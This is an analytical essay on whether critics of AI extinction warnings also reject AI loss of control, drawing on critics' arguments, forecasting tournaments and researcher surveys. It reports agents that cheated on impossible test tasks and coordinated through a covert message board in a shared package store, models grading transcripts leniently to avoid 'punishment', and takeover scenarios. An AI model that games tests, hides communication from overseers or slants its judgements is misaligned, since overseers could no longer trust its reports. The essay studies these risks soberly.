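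Marcus had taken a similar position a year earlier in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, his *Times Literary Supplement* review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The physicist Max Tegmark had called the book the most important of the decade, while *The New York Times* had likened it to Scientology. Marcus placed the truth between these views and advised readers, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." In 2026, he still credits the book with getting people to take AI risk seriously, though he found several flaws in its argument.

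Gary Marcus calls extinction scenarios absurd, but he still worries about other harms from AI. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports that Marcus expects AI to kill some people and thinks companies can't be left to regulate themselves. He also thinks a decade of doom talk has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, and that this concentration of power is itself very dangerous.

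### Whether AI wants anything

The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to object much earlier in the argument. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which was never released. His main point was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us, and he doubted that it had any.

Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, ranks that argument low. He sorts arguments on any big issue into layers. Layer 1 contains whatever comes to mind first, layer 2 the usual replies, layer 3 the replies to those, and so on. He now places his old objections to extinction risk in layer 1, whose arguments make people who have thought about the subject roll their eyes.

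Gowers's answer to the old objection depends on what "want" means. Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means*, quotes him as excluding "subjectively felt urges" and counting only outward behaviour that can reasonably be seen as fulfilling aims. In the same way, we say that a cat wants to come in when it scratches at the door. On this definition, Gowers puts the chance that AI has wants at "basically 100%".

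Gowers's main evidence is the Hugging Face incident. According to Cheung's account of an outside investigation, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on a cybersecurity test in July 2026. The test's creators estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Training had made the agents very persistent, so those with impossible tasks kept looking for ways to cheat. One agent noticed that it could leave messages for others in a shared store of software packages, and about 1,200 agents ended up on the resulting message board.

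This behaviour is hard to describe without mentioning aims, but it is much weaker evidence about which aims a more powerful AI would have. Passing a test is a narrow goal that ends with the test, whereas the case for expecting AI to seek power relies on open-ended goals that more resources would always help it achieve.

Gowers splits the risk of extinction into three factors, which Cheung writes as a formula:

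P(doom) = P(W) × P(K|W) × P(A|K, W)

The old objection was that AI would not have wants, and an example with invented numbers illustrates how much it mattered. If an AI with wants has a 20% chance of wanting to kill us and a 50% chance of being able to, someone who puts the chance that AI will have wants at 10% gets a 1% risk of doom. Someone who is certain that AI will have wants gets a 10% risk. Giving up the objection therefore makes a large difference, but the risk still depends on the other two factors, and Gowers says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position.

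The formula has no term for loss of control. It leaves out an AI that aims to run the world and keep everyone alive, and also one whose industry kills everyone as a side effect. P(doom) could therefore be very small even if the chance of a takeover were high.

Other writers think AI wants very little. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry answers "nothing much". He is replying to three scientists who warned about "evolvable AI"; he and Simon Friederich had earlier published more optimistic arguments about AI and evolution. Evolution matters here because natural selection gave animals their drive to survive by removing those that lacked it. AI systems that never go through anything similar may not acquire such a drive.

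However, training is also a form of selection because it keeps whatever scores well, and that was apparently enough to produce agents that would cheat rather than give up. An AI without a survival instinct could also resist being switched off, because it couldn't finish its task afterwards.

A related objection is that an AI might understand the world without acting on it. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* replies that this definition merges understanding with acting, so any sufficiently intelligent system counts as an agent that shapes the world. That is a good criticism of the definition, but AI companies can still build systems that do both. OpenAI built the agents in the July test to act, and it could do the same with a more intelligent system.

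Either objection, if true, would count against AI seizing power as much as against extinction, but it wouldn't rule out gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require AI to have aims of its own.

Several reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book make a weaker complaint, that its premises are unproven. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, says some of them are not fully explained, and Kraus (2025) titles his review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Unproven premises are a reason to be less confident in the argument, but someone who thinks a premise is unsettled can't also treat it as false.

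Changing Lanes' *Book Review* argued that the book never established that a capable AI must come to want things. When the review ran again, a new introduction described contrary evidence. Anthropic had asked models to grade transcripts. They gave good grades about 74% of the time when told that a bad grade would get the transcript's author "punished", and 3% of the time when told that a good grade would lead to punishment. The models seem to have been grading to prevent punishment rather than to judge the work. They may have been imitating lenient human teachers, but that would still be a want in Gowers's sense.

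### What podcast guests disagree about

Individual critics may not be typical, so a larger sample helps. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyses what guests said about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast is known for two- to three-hour interviews with AI researchers and executives.

Language models broke each guest's statements into conclusions and the premises behind them. Two models did this separately, and a third compared their results with the source and made the final choice. Each premise was classified as a fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a value judgement or a definition. Two doctoral students then checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation.

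The models extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, of which 209 concerned existential risk. Of these, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. In 82% of them, the two conclusions were incompatible. The figure was about 26% for a separate debate about AI and human relationships, where the two sides were often talking about different things.

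For each conflicting pair, the models searched for the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present or past fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definition | about 4% | about 5.5% |

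The two sides mostly disagreed about how AI would behave and what would happen, and much less about what is already true or what would be bad. So the optimists generally did not think extinction or loss of control would be acceptable.

Definitions account for only about 4% of the root disagreements, but that figure may miss confusion between extinction and loss of control, because the study treats existential risk as a single topic. An optimist's denial that AI would kill everyone and a pessimist's warning that humans would lose control could both fall under that heading.

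The study also lists the causal arguments on each side. Ten optimistic arguments, from ten speakers, relied on there being no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Another six held that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it, whereas evolution shaped us. These arguments deny the premises about capability and unintended aims, so they would count against AI seizing power as well as against extinction. But there are only 16 of them, and some of the near-term claims are dated, since much of what counted as the near term in a 2018 interview has already passed.

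### LeCun's case that humans would keep control

Yann LeCun, one of the guests, argues that people could manage the dangers as they arose. He says a future AI trying to manipulate you would have to get past your own AI assistant, which would be at least as smart and would block it like a spam filter. He also argues that every past breakthrough has led to countermeasures, and that new AI techniques spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

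Koçak and colleagues compare his reasoning with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks controlling superintelligence forever is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. He says people would have to write the most complex software ever made without a single bug, and keep it free of bugs for a century or more while the system modified itself. He adds that there are no second chances with existential risks.

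The models traced the conflict to three questions:

- Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
- Can many well-behaved AI systems make a catastrophic failure recoverable?
- Does the history of countermeasures tell us anything about failures that nobody can recover from?

LeCun's argument on the last of these is open to challenge. We know about past countermeasures because people survived to develop them, so the record can't contain a failure that left nobody able to respond. In his spam filter example, he also assumes that the assistants are on our side. If they had the same unintended aims as the attacker, they might let the attack through.

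Yampolskiy's standard seems too strict, though. Banks have run buggy software for decades because they can usually find and fix a fault before it ruins them. Perfect software would be necessary only if any bug could be fatal, and the two men disagree about whether that is true of advanced AI.

If LeCun is right, an AI takeover fails, and both extinction and permanent loss of control become less likely. His argument is less reassuring about gradual disempowerment. People who let an AI assistant decide which messages reach them are safer from manipulation by strangers, but they also give the assistant a lot of influence. Wide access to AI doesn't prevent gradual disempowerment either, because that happens when everyone uses AI.

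### The danger from people

Other critics focus on what humans will do with AI. In 2023 many AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied that the history of technology suggests the greatest risks come from the people who control the technology.

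This reply assumes that people will control AI, which is the point in dispute. The historical pattern is real, but past technologies had no aims, so only people could misuse them. An AI that pursued its own aims would be a new case. If people stay in control, the warning is important, because a few of them could use AI to dominate everyone else.

Carl Franzen shares the concern about people, but he also denies part of the killing step by arguing that a very intelligent AI would value humanity. Such an AI, he writes, "would *not* seek to exterminate us deliberately". This claim covers only deliberate killing, so it doesn't rule out an AI that overheats the planet with its factories. Even for deliberate killing, the argument assumes that intelligence brings good values. Among humans, at least, intelligence doesn't guarantee good values, since clever people have committed mass murder.

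His other argument is that humans could fight back with the help of friendly AI, which would stop AI from taking power. It therefore counts against both extinction and permanent loss of control. Like LeCun's argument, it holds only if at least some of the most powerful systems are trustworthy.

Franzen's only objection is that the worst fears exaggerate the danger to the species. He sees "tremendous value" in political agreements and industry cooperation on AI safety.

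### Ball and the industry's story

Philip Ball rejects the terms of the discussion. He thinks the AI industry has imposed on everyone else the story that AI could destroy humanity. People have long told stories about intelligent machines, and he thinks the companies have exploited these older stories and that the public has been "groomed" for years to react with alarm. He also thinks technology companies have cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand. The claim that AI is dangerous fits this myth because it implies that only special genius could have created something so powerful. He argues that politicians and journalists have few resources for criticising such people and tend to assume that those who build a technology know best.

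Ball (2026) returned to the theme in November in *A New Age of Mathematics Has Arrived*, describing the thinking behind AI as a "fever dream" of technological utopia and religious end times, taken from science fiction.

Ball's criticism has force where a warning relies on trust, though where a belief came from doesn't settle whether it is true. Hubinger gave a number without a derivation, so the main reason to believe it was that he works at Anthropic. If working there makes people more likely to believe in doom whether or not it is coming, his statement is weaker evidence than it looked. The criticism has less force against arguments that outsiders can check. Gowers, who doesn't build AI, has gone through the arguments and become more concerned.

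The philosopher Michael LaBossiere is among those who see a commercial motive for warning of AI doom, namely regulation that keeps out new competitors. He presents this as a point about the claim's usefulness, and says he lacks the expertise to estimate humanity's chances of survival (*Will AI Kill Us All?*, 2026).

In his *Talking Points Memo* article, Josh Marshall objects to the probabilities. He thinks people in AI companies have no framework for assigning them, and he compares their talk to a late-night argument in a student dormitory. His objection applies to near-zero estimates as much as to Hubinger's 10%. He doesn't conclude that the danger is imaginary, and he warns fellow critics against saying reflexively that the companies are just trying to scare us.

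In their complaints, Ball, LaBossiere and Marshall don't deny any of the four premises. They only give reasons to put less trust in the people issuing the warnings, and those reasons apply equally to warnings about loss of control and warnings about extinction.

### Published reasons and private reactions

A critic's published argument may not be why they became a critic. Gowers's old argument was about whether AI has wants, but he writes with unusual openness that part of him had been "actively resisting" thinking about extinction risk because he was afraid of the responsibilities it might bring. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of everyone dying within five years, he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it.

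Other critics may have similar private reasons, or none. Someone who distrusts technology companies, someone who finds the idea of extinction silly and someone who has studied language models closely could all write the same sentence saying that AI has no wants. A writer might also have found the whole argument ridiculous and then attacked whichever premise seemed easiest.

*Why They Disagree* can't avoid this problem. Koçak and colleagues say that the reasoning people express need not match their private reasoning. For 76% of the conclusions, the supporting argument had at least one unstated premise, which the models supplied by assuming that the speaker meant to be coherent. That is a sensible way to read an argument, but it could attribute reasoning to a speaker who only had a hunch.

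Critics also address the specific claim they are responding to. Marcus wrote about extinction because he was responding to a television interview about the human species disappearing within five years. If he did not mention some other outcome, that would not mean he found it plausible.

How a person responds when a reason fails is better evidence of whether they relied on it. Gowers became more worried after giving up his argument about wants, which suggests that he had been less worried partly because of it. Someone who gave up the same argument, moved straight to another and stayed just as sure of the conclusion would probably have had a different reason all along.

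If people warned only that AI may permanently disempower humanity, rather than that it may kill everyone, critics could still fairly make some of their published objections, but others would no longer apply.

| Objection | Premise it denies | Would it still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has explained how AI would kill everyone (Marcus) | The killing step | No |
| A very intelligent AI would value humanity (Franzen) | The killing step | No, since it could value people and still rule them |
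| Machines aren't trying to take over now or soon (Marcus) | Unintended aims and taking power, for now | Yes, for the near future |
| AI has no wants (Gowers in 2025; Boudry) | Unintended aims | Yes against a seizure of power, no against gradual loss |
| Understanding doesn't imply acting (Reason) | The step from capability to taking power | Yes against a seizure of power, no against gradual loss |
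| Countermeasures would keep up (LeCun) | Taking power | Yes, though less clearly against gradual loss |
| People could fight back with friendly AI (Franzen) | Taking power | Yes against a seizure of power |
| The real danger is the people who control AI (Lazar and colleagues) | Taking power, by assumption | Only if people do stay in control |
| The industry has imposed the story on everyone else (Ball) | None | Only as a reason to distrust the industry's warnings |

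## What forecasts and surveys show about the two outcomes

Most published critics don't give probabilities, so readers can't tell from their essays how much more believable they find a loss of control than extinction. Forecasters have to put a number on each outcome. If skeptical forecasters doubt only that everyone would die, their estimates should be much higher for loss of control than for extinction, and closer to those of people who worry about AI. If they doubt that AI will become powerful or escape control, their estimates should be low for both outcomes.

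The clearest way to compare the two outcomes would be to ask the same people how likely AI takeover and extinction each are by the same date. The main studies come close but don't do this. Researchers have compared extinction with mass death, asked when AI will dominate without asking how likely that is by 2100, or combined extinction and disempowerment in a single question.

### Extinction and mass death in the 2022 tournament

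The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before the release of ChatGPT. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them, and the organisers gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and the most accurate of these predictions earned the highest scores.

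An AI catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant a population below 5,000. Hadshar gives the median forecasts:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction as a share of catastrophe, 2050 | 4% | 22% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
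| Extinction as a share of catastrophe, 2100 | 18% | 25% |

The forecasts for 2100 imply fairly similar chances that an AI catastrophe would lead to extinction, about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. If the superforecasters had used the experts' 25% but kept their own 2.13% for catastrophe, their estimate of extinction would have risen only from 0.38% to 0.53%. If they had kept their own 18% but accepted the experts' 12% for catastrophe, it would have risen to 2.1%, most of the way to the experts' 3%. So the groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity, and much less about whether such a disaster would go on to kill nearly everyone.

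In the forecasts for 2050, by contrast, the two disagreements matter about equally. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction would have risen to 0.16% with the experts' figure for the share of catastrophes that end in extinction, and to 0.21% with the experts' figure for the chance of a catastrophe. Both are far below the experts' 1.1%. The superforecasters may have thought that AI would be too weak by 2050 to kill everyone, or that killing the last survivors would take longer.

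The superforecasters thought humanity was more likely to survive a nuclear catastrophe than one caused by AI. They put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice the chance of one caused by AI, but the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons at only 0.074%. Their extinction estimate was less than 2% of their catastrophe estimate for nuclear weapons, compared with 18% for AI. The teams' arguments about remote populations apply to both threats, so the superforecasters must have thought those populations were in more danger from AI.

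The 16 superforecasters with the highest reciprocal scores fit the test's prediction better. They put AI catastrophe by 2100 at 1.82%, close to the figure for superforecasters as a whole, but extinction at 0.088%, less than a quarter of the overall figure. They seem to have found mass death about as believable as their peers did, but the death of nearly everyone much less believable than their peers did. The five top-scoring experts put catastrophe at 3% and extinction at 0.24%, making extinction 8% as likely as catastrophe.

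It isn't clear how much extra weight these people deserve. Nobody has shown that reciprocal scores predict accuracy over many decades. The superforecasters' advantage over the experts also came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts with each other.

All these shares are rough, because the median forecast for extinction and the median forecast for catastrophe may come from different people. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 10%, and the chance of extinction at 0.9%, 0.1% and 1%. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives 0.9/2, or 45%. But the shares for each forecaster are 90%, 5% and 10%, with a median of 10%.

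A more serious limitation is that the tournament defined catastrophe by the number of deaths, not by loss of control. A billion deaths from a virus that terrorists designed with AI would count as an AI catastrophe, but a bloodless AI takeover would not. The tournament therefore provides good evidence of how resilient forecasters think humans are, but little evidence of whether they expect people to keep control.

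### More time, with the same outcome

After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. By AGI they meant cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour, or that changed the world as much as such systems would. The table compares the participants' answers with the ones they gave during the tournament.

| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
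|---|---|---|
| By 2100, from AI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The experts' estimate is nine times the superforecasters' in the first row, six times in the next and only a little over twice in the last. The gap narrows even though the outcome is extinction in every row. Part of the superforecasters' scepticism was about whether extinction would come this century.

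But the median superforecaster still gave humanity a 97% chance of surviving to 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070. The comparison isn't exact, because the follow-up question covered extinction from any cause and did not set a threshold of 5,000 people.

Participants who gave low estimates didn't necessarily dismiss the subject. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce various existential risks, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share.

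### Sceptics and worried experts compare notes

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, followed it with a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field well. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

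The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues used a narrower definition than the one given earlier. It required humanity to go extinct or suffer an "unrecoverable collapse", meaning that for at least a million years either the population stayed below one million or the world economy produced less than $1 trillion a year. The definition did not include AI systems ruling a rich and numerous humanity forever.

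Neither group changed its estimates much. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously.

The researchers also asked about a wider set of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) singled out the result that even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. The sceptics' median estimate for the wider set over that period was 30%, compared with 40% for the concerned group.

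It would be easy to conclude that the sceptics had only ever disbelieved in extinction. But moving from 0.12% to 30% changes both the outcome and the date. The forecasts for 2100 show what happens when only the outcome changes:

| Outcome caused by AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned | Concerned ÷ sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| More than 60% of people die within five years | 1% | 32% | 32 |
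| At least one of the wider set of harms | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 |

The sceptics' estimate rises from about 1 in 800 to 1 in 13, while the concerned group's less than doubles. On this measure the sceptics respond as the test predicts, with much stronger disbelief in extinction and collapse than in lesser harms.

Measured in percentage points, though, the gap between the groups doesn't shrink. It is about 20 points for existential catastrophe, 31 for the deaths of 60% of people and 27 for the wider set. The ratio is more useful for judging whether someone finds an outcome unbelievable, because 0.12% is close to dismissal and 7.6% isn't. But the gap in points better reflects how differently the groups expect the century to go, and it remains large. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups disagree about more than whether a very small number of people would survive an AI catastrophe.

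The wider set also includes harms that have little to do with losing control. The sceptics gave a 4% chance that people would misuse AI and cause a large drop in human well-being by 2100. That is twice the concerned group's 2%, and more than half as large as the sceptics' figure for the whole set. A dictator, for example, could use AI to cause such a drop while staying in power. The rise from 0.12% to 7.6% is therefore weak evidence that the sceptics found rule by AI believable.

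The remaining convergence comes from time:

| Period in which one of the wider harms first occurs | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of them by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The concerned group puts most of the danger in this century, while the sceptics spread it over the next thousand years. (The sceptics' first three figures add up to about 40%, not 30%, because medians don't have to add up.) One sceptic, given the pseudonym James in the report, said his view would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. He thought it would take a long time to build such an AI, a long time for it to go wrong and a long time for it to kill everyone.

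The groups differed most about whether AI would deliberately cause human extinction. The concerned group put the chance of this at 12% by 2100, and the sceptics put it at 0.02%. For people deliberately using AI to cause extinction, the figures were 0.5% and 0.03%. Both groups thought this was unlikely, so their main dispute was about what goals and abilities AI systems would have.

The sceptics' very small estimates deserve some caution. Their final estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe ranged from one in a million to 2%, a factor of 20,000. One sceptic raised an estimate tenfold after noticing that any future change would almost certainly be upwards, and later revised it again "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

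### When AI would displace humans

For the study's closest question to loss of control, participants gave the year, if any, by which they expected to agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force determining the future. To count, AI had to dominate people at least as thoroughly as people dominated other animals in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

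The 405-year gap shows how strongly the sceptics doubted that AI would dominate soon. But only three of the 11 answered "never", which the researchers take to mean they thought displacement less than 50% likely. So most of the people who put existential catastrophe near one in a thousand this century expected AI to run the world eventually.

One sceptic wrote, "When we get to vastly superintelligent AI, of course it will take power," but expected it to have human-friendly values because it would learn from human data and develop from earlier systems that had done the same. Another, called Flint, asked why people assumed relentless hostility, and suggested "subjugation or even uneven cooperation" as alternatives to extinction, though subjugation would plainly be disempowerment.

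Estimating the probability for 2100 from a median date requires an assumption about how the chance is spread over time. Suppose a sceptic thinks displacement has a 50% chance of happening by 2450, with the same chance each year until it happens. The chance that it happens by 2100 is then about 12% (1 − 0.5^(77/427)), a hundred times the sceptics' 0.12% for existential catastrophe. The sceptics' actual probability of displacement by 2100 is probably lower, since most of their reasons for choosing a late date concern the early years.

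The sceptics thought there might be a long tail of important tasks that AI could not do, as with self-driving cars. They also expected robots to improve more slowly than software, and thought people might develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely. None of these reasons concerns the step in which AI kills people. The sceptics accepted that AI would become very capable. They gave a 90% chance that by 2100 it would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, and the concerned group gave 88%.

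The concerned group also considered displacement more likely than catastrophe. A median date of 2045 means the typical member thought displacement at least 50% likely by then, but the group put existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. Someone who held both views would have to think displacement led to extinction or collapse by 2100 in at most 40% of cases.

Displacement could happen without an AI takeover, since people might choose to hand decisions to AI advisers or gradually merge with AI. Several participants said they would not necessarily mind being displaced. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its definition of takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad. Its definition of existential catastrophe is also narrow. One critic told the institute's researchers that it covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected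 from AI, because he thought a typical takeover would leave a booming economy and a fair number of people alive. The researchers replied that they had wanted a broader definition but had struggled to write one that a judge could apply.

One concerned participant gave a separate figure, 10%, for a takeover without extinction. During the project, this person cut their estimate of existential catastrophe from 65% to 55%, partly because an AI might keep people alive to trade with distant aliens or might need time to use up the Earth's resources. If the whole 55% also came from takeovers, their estimate for any takeover would be 65%, and about 85% of takeovers would end in catastrophe.

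### One question for both outcomes

Much larger surveys of AI researchers exist, but the best-known one can't separate the two outcomes. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, received answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. The survey took place in autumn 2023. Each respondent saw one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

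| What respondents gave a probability for | Median | Mean | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |

Someone who answers 5% could mean 5% for disempowerment and almost 0% for extinction, or the reverse, so the headline results don't show which outcome researchers find believable.

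The table also contains an inconsistency. The loss-of-control outcome is narrower, because any extinction caused by humans' inability to control AI would also be caused by AI advances. It therefore can't be more likely, yet its median was twice as high. No respondent contradicted themselves, because nobody saw both questions. But the difference in means is about 2.7 standard errors, more than chance would usually produce. Grace and colleagues also report the same pattern from 2022, when the medians were again 5% and 10%.

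Mentioning control raised the estimates even though the outcome stayed the same. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have assumed that humans would be unable to control AI and estimated only what would follow. People may find a disaster more believable when they hear that it would begin with a loss of control, which would fit the suggestion that extinction alone is harder to believe. The survey can't confirm this, because it had no question about extinction alone.

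Other changes of wording had larger effects. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the researchers asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Grace and colleagues also describe an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of other rare events, such as dying from lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X" gave estimates almost a million times lower. That difference is far larger than the one between superforecasters and experts in the tournament, although tournament participants had months to think.

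Critics have used this experiment to question the 5% median, suggesting that people unused to small probabilities write 5% when they mean something tiny. Katja Grace, the survey's lead researcher, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that someone whose real guess was one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject also gave numbers similar to or slightly higher than those from respondents who hadn't.

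Another criticism is that people worried about AI were more likely to take part. Only 15% of those invited answered. But the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, not its risks, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given the social effects of superhuman AI little or no thought, which is a good answer to the claim that a few worried people produced the result.

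The survey results don't help separate extinction from disempowerment, as AI Impacts admits. Grace thinks literal extinction may account for little of the probability, because some respondents wrote about other outcomes and AI researchers often seem more worried about those. She says that shortening the results to "risk of extinction" could therefore mislead. Her evidence is mostly anecdotal, but if she is right, many researchers who gave 5% or 10% might agree with critics who doubt that AI would kill everyone.

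### Newer surveys

In a February 2026 survey, 59 people at a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a single probability for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" before 2100, so the results don't separate the two outcomes. The median was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Most respondents had chosen to work on such risks, so their answers don't represent AI researchers in general.

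Their comments are more useful than the median because some separated extinction from disempowerment. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be a bad thing. Another thought that killing everyone would be fairly hard. A third thought extinction would quite probably follow if humans gave up control. They also disagreed about what disempowerment meant, and at least two didn't count a future in which AI was in charge but human values still shaped what it did. Two people with the same expectations could therefore have given very different answers.

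Researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI and let them answer in their own words. Karanam concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that most were not preoccupied with extinction. Malicious use was the most common concern, at 10.6% of answers.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
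| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Control and disempowerment together make up at most 5% of answers, not far above the 3.4% for existential risk. One might expect a much larger gap if many researchers found extinction absurd but took loss of control seriously. But the categories overlap. Karanam gives "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" as an example of existential risk, so a worry about takeover could be counted there.

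The question also measures what is most on people's minds, not what they think is likely. A researcher might give a 10% chance of extinction and still worry most about fake news, which is already here, so these answers don't contradict the 5% median. AI Impacts reports a response rate of only 4% for what appears to be the same survey.

### How the tournament's AI forecasts turned out

By late 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI, and superforecasters had underestimated it more.

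In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and experts 8.6%. Across that result and three tests of language models, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% for experts.

These misses weaken the superforecasters' case that powerful AI is far away, and its distance would be a reason to doubt both extinction and loss of control. The misses have less bearing on whether an AI in power would kill everyone, because a mathematics test doesn't show whether it would spare people or could find them all. The superforecasters' conditional forecasts suggest how much expecting powerful AI sooner would change their estimate of extinction. When they assumed AGI by 2070, their estimate of extinction by 2100 rose more than fourfold, but only to 1%.

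The Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views about existential risk. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they didn't underestimate every technology. So far, these results give little reason to prefer the experts' 3% estimate for extinction to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

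In 2023, the median sceptic gave a 1% chance that by the end of 2030 evaluators would find AI models able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The concerned group's median was 25%. If evaluators did find such models, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 from 0.1% to 1%. Even if AI systems had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the sceptics' estimate would be only 1.3%.

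## Whether restating the risk changes the claim

The sceptics' 1.3% did not cover a future in which AI systems rule a rich and numerous humanity forever. People who worry about AI could warn about such a future directly, in either of two ways:

- AI may permanently disempower humanity.
- AI may kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity.

Neither restatement assumes that AI kills everyone, so a critic who rejects only that step needs another objection. But both depend on two premises: that humans could never regain power, which depends on whether recovery keeps getting harder, and that losing power would be very bad. A warning about extinction needs almost no argument for the equivalent premises, because extinction is plainly permanent and few people doubt it would be bad. The restatements need more, because a comfortable life under AI rule might end one day, and some people might like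 it.

Strictly, the two restatements cover the same futures, because extinction also ends human influence. But most listeners will take "disempowered" to describe people who are still alive, so they will hear two different claims. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI takeover, that any takeover would be permanent, and that a quarter of takeovers would kill everyone. The chance of extinction is then 2.5%, the chance of survival without power is 7.5%, and the chance of either is 10%.

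"Extinction or disempowerment" can't be less likely than extinction alone, but disempowerment with survivors can be. Someone who sees a 10% chance of AI takeover, and thinks 95% of takeovers would kill everyone, would put extinction at 9.5% and disempowerment with survivors at 0.5%. If this person warned only about living under AI rule, they would leave out extinction, which makes up nearly all of the risk they see.

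### What the definitions have always covered

Critics may suspect that people who restate the risk are falling back on a safer claim because they can't defend a bold one. Philosophers call the dishonest version of this a motte-and-bailey, in which an arguer makes a bold claim, swaps it for a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one once the challenger has left. The name comes from a type of medieval castle with a courtyard that was hard to defend (the bailey) and a mound with a tower where people sheltered from attack (the motte).

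The broader claim is not new, however. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that could either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted such risks into four groups:

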